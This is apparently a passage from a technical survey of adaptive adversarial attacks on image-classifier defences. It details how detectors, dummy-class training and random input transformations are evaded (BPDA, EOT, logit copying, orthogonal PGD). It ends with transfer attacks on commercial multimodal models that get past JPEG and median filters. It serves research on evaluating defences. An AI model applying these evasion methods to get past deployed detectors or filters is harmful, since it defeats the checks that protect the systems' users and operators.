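Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. Three used a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. Two compared the statistical distributions of ordinary and adversarial images. Of the last two, one blurred the image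 and the other randomised the network, to see whether the wrong label remained.

A static version of the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack was enough to show that six of the ten detectors were much weaker than reported. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA. It caught 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples, but only by also rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

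One PCA detector worked on MNIST because adversarial digits used the last few principal components far more than ordinary digits did. Those components mostly describe the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to lighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by leaving those components unchanged.

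The blurring defence can be defeated by a more confident attack or by one that accounts for the blur. Blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence MNIST examples, and raising the confidence until the examples survived required changes three times as large. But because blurring averages neighbouring pixels, Carlini and Wagner could add it to the network as an extra layer and attack the result, which required no larger changes than attacking the undefended network.

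For detectors that are networks themselves, they treated "adversarial" as one more class. Let the classifier have $N$ classes with logits $Z_i$, and let the detector output a number $D$ that is positive when it flags the image. The combined network has the logits

$$G_i = Z_i \ \text{ for } i \leq N, \qquad G_{N+1} = (D+1)\cdot \max_j Z_j$$

Suppose the highest class logit is 8. If $D = 0.5$, the extra class gets 12 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If $D = -0.25$, the extra class gets 6 and the system keeps the classifier's label. An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on $G$, aimed at one of the first $N$ classes, therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The formula also keeps $G$ on roughly the same scale as the logits. If its values varied by several orders of magnitude, no single constant $c$ could balance the loss against the size of the change to the image.

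The table gives the average $L_2$ change that the adaptive attacks needed. The last two detectors required different objectives.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
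| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Kernel density measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images with the same label. It failed on CIFAR-10 even against the static attack, since 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the photographs they came from. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first altered an image to fool the classifier, then kept altering it with an extra loss term that reached zero once the image looked more typical than half the training set. People could begin to notice the changes.

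The dropout detector runs the network 30 times, switching off different random neurons each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. It caught 75% of static adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner built this variance into $G$ and attacked $G$, the detector still caught 60%. A tester who stopped there could have reported that the defence withstood an adaptive attack.

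Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a mismatch of scale, because the detector computes the variance from softmax probabilities rather than logits. Their next attack did not use the variance directly. They sampled several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of neurons off, and looked for an image that every copy assigned to the target class, since the variance is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as on the undefended network, with an average $L_2$ of 1.1, though they still judged the changes imperceptible. They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

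### Three detectors at once

He and colleagues tested whether several of these detectors would do better together. On CIFAR-10 they combined the separate network, the inner-layer network and kernel density, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. To attack the combination, they only had to set $D$ to the highest of the three detectors' outputs and attack $G$ as before. The average $L_2$ change rose about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.18 is less than one brightness level per colour value.

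He and colleagues suspected that examples which fool one detector tend to fool the others, so they attacked each detector alone and tried the results on the other two:

| Examples made against | Fool separate network | Fool inner-layer network | Fool kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

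The high figures in the last column are weak evidence of transfer, because kernel density barely works on CIFAR-10. About half the examples transferred between the two networks, so transfer cannot fully explain why the combination was easy to beat. Each network was also easy to fool on its own, and an attack that targets both at once does not depend on transfer.

### What the odds test measures

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches how the logits move. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $i$ any other class. The detector computes how much class $i$ gains on $y$, averaged over many draws of the noise $\delta$:

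$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_y(x+\delta)\big] - \big[Z_i(x) - Z_y(x)\big]$$

Some classes gain on each other more readily than others, so the detector standardises each score by its mean and spread on clean images. It flags the image if any class gains on the predicted class by more than the threshold for that pair. If an attack has made the model classify a cat as a dog, noise tends to undo part of the attack, and "cat" gains on "dog" by an unusual amount. The class that gains most is also a good guess at the correct label.

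On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of PGD examples and flagged only 0.2% of clean images. On ImageNet, at 2/255, it detected more than 99% for every network that Roth and colleagues tried.

The odds test's detection rate stayed nearly constant as PGD's steps increased from 10 to 1,000, and it rose as the perturbation budget increased. Greater confidence did not defeat the test either. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network using the Carlini–Wagner loss at κ = 50, the margin that reduced LID's detection rate to less than 2%. The odds test still caught more than 96% of the examples at a 1% false positive rate, except when the added noise was extremely faint.

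Unlike the feature squeezing score, the odds test's score is computed directly from the logits, so when the wrong class's lead falls from 30 logits to 15, the score rises by 15.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why both mild and strong attacks fail by splitting the score into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

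The first part is high if noise often changes the prediction. The second is high if the network is very sure of its answer on the image without noise. To pass, an image needs a low sum. Some invented numbers show how different attacks fare:

| Image | Lead of $y$ without noise ($s_2$) | Lead of $y$ with noise ($-s_1$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
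| PGD | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The κ = 0 example sits at the decision boundary, so noise pushes it back to the correct class. The PGD example keeps its wrong label under noise, but the wrong class's lead was so abnormally large that the detector can identify the example by how far that lead falls.

The last row shows Roth and colleagues' own defence-aware attack, which used EOT, averaging PGD's gradients over 100 noisy copies of the image. The test still caught 71.4% of the examples, at a false positive rate of 4.5%, and they concluded that even an attacker who knows about the defence could not evade it. But averaging only makes the error persist under noise. The attack was still maximising the error, so it kept producing leads that no clean image has.

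### Copying a clean image's logits

The attacker therefore needs a wrong answer with ordinary confidence. Hosseini and colleagues computed the average logits of clean images in each class, $h_t$, and the average logits of the same images with noise added, $h'_t$. Their attack searches for an image $x'$ that reproduces both profiles for the target class $t$:

$$0.25\,\big\|Z(x') - h_t\big\|_2 + 0.75\,\big\|Z(x'+\delta) - h'_t\big\|_2$$

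Within a budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The odds test flagged at most 2.2% of them, while it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images.

Tramèr and colleagues independently found a similar attack, which matches the input's logits to those of a single clean image from another class. It always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the test that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught only 10%, because its thresholds had to be more lenient to keep false alarms at the same level. Averaging with EOT had failed for Roth and colleagues, but when Tramèr and colleagues applied it to the new objective, detection fell to 0%.

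Hosseini and colleagues also tried training the detector on such examples. They replaced the fixed test with a small neural network that takes the logits with and without noise as input. After training on the logit-copying examples, it caught 62.7% of new ones. When they added the detector's loss to the attack, the detector caught 1.7%. They then alternated for 25 rounds between attacking the detector and retraining it on the results. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original logit-copying examples but only 2.9% of those made against it, at a 5% false positive rate.

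By contrast, *GAT* reported success with detectors trained on examples made to fool them. The difference may be partly because this detector receives only twenty numbers per image, and the attacker can adjust all of them.

Logit copying is also likely to be limited by adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues note makes it hard for an attacker to reproduce another class's logits with a small change to the input. They leave open how well the odds test would work on top of an adversarially trained classifier.

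### When the two goals pull in opposite directions

Most attacks on detectors minimise a weighted sum, $L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$, where $L$ is low when the classifier gives the target label and $g$ is low when the detector accepts the input. If λ is too high, the search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. If λ is too low, the search produces a very confident error that the detector rejects. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its allowed perturbation on a condition it has already met. The right λ may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works. Carlini and Wagner's earlier two-stage attack on kernel density avoided part of this problem by allowing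 a different constant in each stage.

Bryniarski and colleagues remove λ. At each step, their selective attack follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not yet give the image the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does.

The weakness of this scheme is that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the one before. The orthogonal attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. If $u$ is the direction that most improves one goal and $v$ the direction that most improves the other, the step is

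$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Take an image with two pixels. Suppose fooling the classifier calls for a move in the direction $u = (3, 4)$ and evading the detector calls for a move in the direction $v = (-1, 0)$. Moving along $u$ would brighten the first pixel, which the detector reacts to. The formula gives $(0, 4)$, which leaves the first pixel unchanged and still makes progress against the classifier. Over a small step, the detector's score stays about the same. If the gradients were exactly opposed, the step would be zero, but an image with thousands of pixels usually has some direction that helps one goal without hurting the other.

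They tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on the first three of them. The honeypot detector, from *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plants patterns in the classifier that attacks find easily, and then looks for traces of them. Dense-layer analysis feeds the classifier's activations to a second network. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a copy that works on a transformed image. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows targeted success rates with a 5% false positive rate and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels:

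| Detector | In the defenders' tests | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | – | 98.8% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even when the detectors rejected half of all clean images, the best attack on each succeeded at least 62% of the time.

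FGSM, a simple attack, cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the honeypot detector separated the adversarial examples from clean images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

Projection did not always help. Against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded less than half as often as the selective one. The results also do not show how much either attack gains over a weighted sum with a well-tuned λ, because they are compared with the defenders' own tests. The steganalysis result comes from a reimplementation in which a small neural network replaces the detector's original final stage. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to new defences.

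### Dummy classes

Some recent classifiers have a second condition built into their list of labels. A defence called DUCAT gives a network with $K$ classes $K$ extra "dummy" classes, one for each real class. It trains the network to label clean images of cats "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". In use, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that moves a cat image into its dummy class does not change the final label.

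An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the correct class's logit below the highest of the others. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 5, "dummy cat" 8 and "dog" 3. The attack has met its criterion, because "cat" no longer has the highest logit. But the system still answers "cat", so a tester who scores the final labels counts the image as correctly classified. More steps do not help, because the defence is trained so that the gradient keeps leading towards the dummy class.

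Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, published in March, correct the criterion. If $y$ is the right class and $y+K$ its dummy, the attack succeeds only when

$$\max(Z_y,\, Z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} Z_i < 0$$

In the example, the left side is 8 − 3 = 5, so the attack still has a logit gap of 5 to close. DAWA raises the training loss for the real class and its dummy together, giving more weight to whichever has the higher logit. The weight shifts smoothly as the difference between the two logits changes. A version that switched abruptly between the two classes did worse, probably because the logit of the class it was ignoring could rise again in the meantime.

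Yu and colleagues tested three adversarial training methods, each combined with DUCAT. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, which took 4,900 steps, and under two versions of DAWA. The longer version also targets specific classes.

| Training method with DUCAT | Data | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
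| MART | CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| PGD-AT | CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| Consistency-AT | CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

DAWA took three steps to surpass AutoAttack's final result against PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The paper's opening chart gives somewhat different figures for this defence, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA, but the gap between the two attacks is about as wide.

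DAWA does not break the defence completely, since it still classifies 29.52% of attacked images correctly. But the dummy classes may have left the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have. Roth and colleagues measured 55.2% accuracy for an ordinary adversarially trained network under PGD at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the PGD attack was weaker than DAWA.

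### Maximal strength with two conditions

For a classifier alone, the strongest attack within a budget is the one that produces the most confident error. With a detector, call the wrong class's lead $m_c$, and let $m_d$ be the distance by which the detector's score stays below its threshold. The attack succeeds only if both are positive, so a better definition of the strongest attack is the one that solves

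$$\max_{x'}\ \min\big(m_c(x'),\, m_d(x')\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x') \leq d_{\max}$$

By this measure, an example at κ = 50 is a weak attack on the odds test, because its $m_c$ is large but its $m_d$ is negative. The same definition covers dummy classes if the two margins are the wrong class's leads over the correct class and over its dummy. The result is Yu and colleagues' criterion with the sign reversed.

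The definition does not include a method for finding the solution. The two margins usually have different units, so a tester has to choose how to scale them, and a bad choice can misdirect the search just as a bad λ does. It therefore helps to report how often a failed attack met each condition separately. If the attack nearly always fools the classifier and nearly always gets caught, as FGSM did against the honeypot detector, the tester should change the objective before concluding that the detector works.

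## Compression, smoothing and random changes before the classifier

An attacker facing an input transformation only has to make the classifier mislabel the transformed input, and doesn't also have to evade a detector. A gradient-based attack can still struggle if the transformation has no useful gradient or changes at random each time it runs.

### Five transformations for ImageNet

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five defences on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping and rescaling cuts out 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels and enlarges each to full size, which shifts and magnifies the attacker's pattern, then averages the classifier's predictions. Bit-depth reduction, which feature squeezing uses inside its detector, here rounds each colour value to 3 bits. JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, discards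 fine detail.

Total variation minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Let $m$ be 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. It then looks for the image $z$ that minimises

$$\|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The first term keeps $z$ close to the surviving pixels. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth pictures. With a suitable $\lambda$ (Guo and colleagues used 0.03), faint speckle disappears and strong edges mostly remain.

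Image quilting rebuilds the whole picture from patches of unmodified training images. For each 5 by 5 patch of the input, it randomly picks one of the ten most similar patches in a database of a million, then joins the chosen patches along inconspicuous seams. The attacker can only influence which patches the method picks, and none of the attacker's pixels appear in the result.

In the grey-box tests, the attacker had the classifier and its weights but did not know about the transformation. In the black-box tests, the attacker worked on an ordinary network, while the defender used one retrained on transformed images. Both are static attacks. Guo and colleagues measured the budget as a normalised $L_2$ distance, which is the $L_2$ size of the change divided by the $L_2$ size of the image. These are the grey-box accuracies at 0.06, with networks retrained for each defence:

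| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

The black-box results were much better. A combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting kept accuracy at about 71% under all four attacks, compared with 75.1% on unmodified images.

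Guo and colleagues used a weak version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, even for a static attack. They ran it for 100 steps at κ = 0 and reached the larger budgets by multiplying the finished perturbation by a constant. This moves the image further along the shortest route to the decision boundary, but that direction does not necessarily lead to a confident error.

They also criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Yet they tested no attacker who knew about the transformation. They argued instead that median filtering is probably weak against such an attacker because gradients pass through it, so a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. Total variation minimisation and quilting have both properties.

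### A gradient for a rounding step

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for the first of those two properties, and rounding is the simplest case. Let $q$ be the rounding function and $J$ the classifier's loss. The attacker wants to know how $J(q(x))$ responds to pixel $i$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J(q(x))}{\partial x_i} = q'(x_i) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z = q(x)}$$

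The second factor is an ordinary gradient, taken at the rounded image. The first is the slope of a staircase, which is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the product is zero too. But rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so $q(x) \approx x$, and the slope of $x$ itself is 1. BPDA puts 1 in place of $q'$:

$$\nabla_x J(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z J(z)\big|_{z = q(x)}$$

With 3 bits, the allowed values are multiples of 1/7. A pixel at 0.48 is 3.36 sevenths, which rounds to 3/7, or 0.43. Suppose the loss would rise if the rounded pixel were brighter. The true gradient is zero, because 0.49 also rounds to 0.43. BPDA gives a positive gradient, so the attack keeps brightening the pixel. After three steps of 0.01 it reaches 0.51, which rounds to 4/7, or 0.57. The attacker has changed the pixel by about 8 brightness levels out of 255, but the classifier's input has changed by about 36. If brightness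 values are spread evenly, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can move about 22% of them across a rounding threshold in the desired direction.

The real rounding step has to stay in the forward pass, because using the identity in both passes would give a static attack on the undefended classifier. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is only approximate. It also needs a stand-in that resembles the real transformation, and it works less well on diffusion purifiers because it lacks a close one.

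A related defence, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors' attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 50% within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0% by replacing each jump in the encoding with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. When the inventors added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network weaker, apparently because the network had trained against a poor attack. The inventors' results already contained a sign that their white-box attack was weak, because it only cut accuracy to 80%, while examples transferred from another network cut it to 67% with far less information.

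### Averaging over random crops

EOT deals with randomness. The attacker cannot know which crop $t$ the defence will draw, so the attack raises the average loss over all of them. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of $n$ crops approximates it:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x J(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(t_j(x))$$

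Cropping and enlarging an image is linear, so $t(x) = Cx$ for some matrix $C$, and the gradient for one crop is $C^{\top}\nabla J(Cx)$. Multiplying by $C^{\top}$ returns each entry to its place in the full image and puts zeros outside the crop. A 90 by 90 crop covers only 16% of a 224 by 224 image, so one crop gives no information about the other 84%. With 30 random crops, the average pixel lies in about five of them.

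Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 4 in one crop and lowers it by 1 in each of two others. The average change is positive, so EOT brightens the pixel, whereas an attack that used one of the three crops, chosen at random, would darken it two times out of three.

Attacking cropping requires only expectation over transformation (EOT), and attacking bit-depth reduction or JPEG compression requires only backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Athalye and colleagues combined the two against total variation minimisation and quilting. They ran the real transformation several times, treated it as the identity in the backward pass and averaged the gradients. They first reproduced the original result, in which the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60%. Their attack then reduced accuracy to 0%, and the classifier gave the randomly chosen target label every time.

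The size of the changes is less certain. Athalye and colleagues give the limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, which they equate with a normalised $L_2$ distance of 0.01, but their summary table lists 0.005. In a typical photograph, whose colour values have a root mean square near 0.5, a normalised distance of 0.01 is a root-mean-square change of 0.005, or about one brightness level. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 is about thirteen levels, or a normalised distance of about 0.1, which would exceed the 0.06 in Guo and colleagues' comparison. They also note that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

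They also attacked Xie and colleagues' random defence, which enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it with black at a random position, allowing about 12,500 different results. Xie and colleagues had optimised against a small fixed set of these, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and wrote that attacking many more would be "computationally impossible". EOT draws a fresh sample at each step, so it doesn't need to go through them all. Within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, it cut accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

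### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If 12,500 variations are too few, a defender can use more. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many individually weak transformations into one defence, BaRT. It picks several transformations at random and applies them in random order with random settings. The pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, colour changes, greyscale conversion and denoising, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). By the formula in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), there are about 12 trillion ways to choose and order ten of 25 transformations, before counting their settings.

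Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against PGD and an attack combining BPDA and EOT, at budgets up to 32/255, and reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. According to a summary on NVIDIA's developer site, accuracy under attack was 57.1%, with EOT using up to 40 samples, and targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. The 57.1% is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

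This was an adaptive test, and its weak point was the stand-ins. For most transformations, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate the effect and used that network's gradients. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, whose code was not public, and compared several ways of computing gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps:

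| Gradients | Full BaRT | BaRT with differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

Networks trained to imitate the transformations worked less well in the attack than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, but cropping and enlarging a 224 by 224 image can move a pixel much further. The networks had also trained on untransformed images but received partly transformed ones in the attack, and one bad gradient in a chain of ten can spoil the rest.

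### Steps, samples and variance

Even the 25% probably overstates BaRT's robustness, because 40 steps is a short search for a defence this random. To find out how much a longer and better search achieves, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this type that they could. They used only differentiable transformations, so that attacks could not fail for lack of gradients, and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. The defence's accuracy on Imagenette at 16/255 was 70.8% under the standard EOT attack and 6.3% under their own attack.

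They explain the gap by the variance of the gradients. If $\sigma$ is the typical error in one sampled gradient, the error remaining after $T$ steps is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Averaging $n$ samples at each step divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$. More samples therefore shrink only the second term, while more steps shrink both. The bound assumes a smooth, convex problem, which an attack on a neural network is not, but the measurements broadly agree with it. The table shows accuracy on the tuned defence for three attacks:

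| Steps × samples per step | Standard EOT | Loss on averaged logits | The same, plus skip-connection gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 82.3% | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| 200 × 10 | 73.4% | 66.1% | 63.8% |
| 800 × 10 | 71.7% | 58.3% | 51.7% |
| 200 × 5 | 74.8% | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| 200 × 20 | 76.1% | 62.5% | 59.6% |

In the last column, accuracy falls by about six points each time the steps double from 200 to 800, and by three or four each time the samples double. The standard attack gains nothing from extra samples and almost nothing beyond 200 steps. A tester who checked only that attack could conclude that the search had converged and that the defence was about 70% robust.

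The better attacks differ in how they handle the samples. Standard EOT computes a training loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The improved version averages the logits first and then takes the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one, which gives less erratic gradients. The skip-connection method gives more weight to gradients that travel through the network's shortcuts, where the transformed copies agree more. Sitawarin and colleagues then added momentum, which blends each gradient with those from earlier steps and so averages over time as well:

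| Attack on the tuned defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 70.8% |
| Standard EOT, same order of transformations for all samples in a step | 51.4% |
| Better loss and skip-connection gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum with the standard loss | 23% |
| All improvements together | 6.3% |

Fixing the order within each step slightly biases the gradient, but it helped by making the gradients less variable. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off.

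AutoAttack was less effective than plain EOT, leaving accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is random. An attacker does better to continue until misclassification is likely under most of the defence's random changes.

The measured accuracy of other random defences also depends on how hard the attack searches. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a noise-based defence kept about 40% accuracy or more when the attacker optimised against a single draw of the noise, but an attack using many draws could reduce it to 0%. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of EOT samples from 5 to 20 lowered a newer defence's accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and about 19 points at 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 samples still lowered accuracy by 6.3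 points at 8/255, so the figure for 20 samples probably overstates the defence's robustness too.

Some robustness did remain in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, mostly on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
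| Adversarial training alone | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts BaRT among the few defences that keep some robustness against attacks tailored to them, citing 29% on CIFAR-10. This is true, but ordinary adversarial training did better in the comparison above, and adding random transformations to it made it worse on both datasets. Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples, and 50 attack steps, the most that Sitawarin and colleagues could feasibly run during training, were too few.

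### When the extra samples are unnecessary

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measured attack strength by the total number of gradients, steps multiplied by samples. They then repeated published attacks on random defences with one sample per step, which amounts to switching EOT off:

| Defence | Published attack | Success | One sample per step | Success |
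|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 gradients | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 gradients | 100% | 200 | 100% |

Two hundred gradients were enough to break the defence whose inventors had called a broad attack computationally impossible. Against random cropping, the attack also had to take smaller steps. Each step used a single crop, which covers about 9% of the 299 by 299 images in this test, but over 1,000 steps the average pixel falls inside about ninety crops. An iterative attack averages over the randomness even without EOT, as long as no single step moves the image too far. EOT becomes useful only when the defence is so random that successive gradients mostly point in different directions, as with BaRT.

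Adding more randomness has its own cost, since the classifier has to cope with it. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class centres on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker may shift an input by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The last column is the product of the two before it:

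| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues point to the third column, which rises when randomness is added, falls after retraining, and returns to its starting value with a majority vote. The defence therefore protects only until the classifier has fully adjusted to it. The last column is even stronger evidence against the defence, because at this budget the random shift never increases the share of inputs that survive the attack. The third column rises only because the shift makes the classifier get more of the vulnerable inputs wrong without any attack. The last column does vary at other budgets,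 but a paper that counts only initially correct images can still report a gain that comes partly from lost accuracy.

### What randomness costs an attacker

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that randomness makes attacks take a lot of computation. An attack that needs 1,000 steps with ten samples per step computes 10,000 gradients per image, while ten-step PGD computes ten. According to NVIDIA's summary, the computation needed to attack BaRT is prohibitive.

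Athalye and colleagues reject this argument. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They are right about attackers who have the weights, since computing time is cheap compared with what a successful attack may be worth. The argument they reject is stronger for attackers who can only send images to a system and read its answers. These attackers must send each image $M$ times to average out the noise, so a fixed number of queries allows only one $M$th as many improvements. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) finds that random noise does help against such attackers, though it somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy. Even in that setting, averaging weakened the random defences when the attacker had no extra queries.

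Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their attacks that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless it has a principled role in the design. An attacker can also avoid repeated queries by making the adversarial example on another model and sending it to the defended model once.

### JPEG and median filters on multimodal models in 2026

Researchers now use transfer attacks against commercial models that read images, and they often test whether the old filters stop these attacks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) alter a source image until several public image encoders give it much the same features as a chosen target image. They then ask a commercial model to describe the altered image. The attack succeeds if a judging model rates the description as matching the target's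 subject.

They tried six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 image pairs for each and a budget of 16/255. These are the average success rates for their attack and for MPCAttack, the strongest earlier one:

| Processing before the model | Jia and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% |
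| Rounding to 4 bits | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| ComDefend (learned purifier) | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| 3 by 3 median filter | 60.5% | 38.2% |
| DISCO (learned purifier) | 58.7% | 38.2% |

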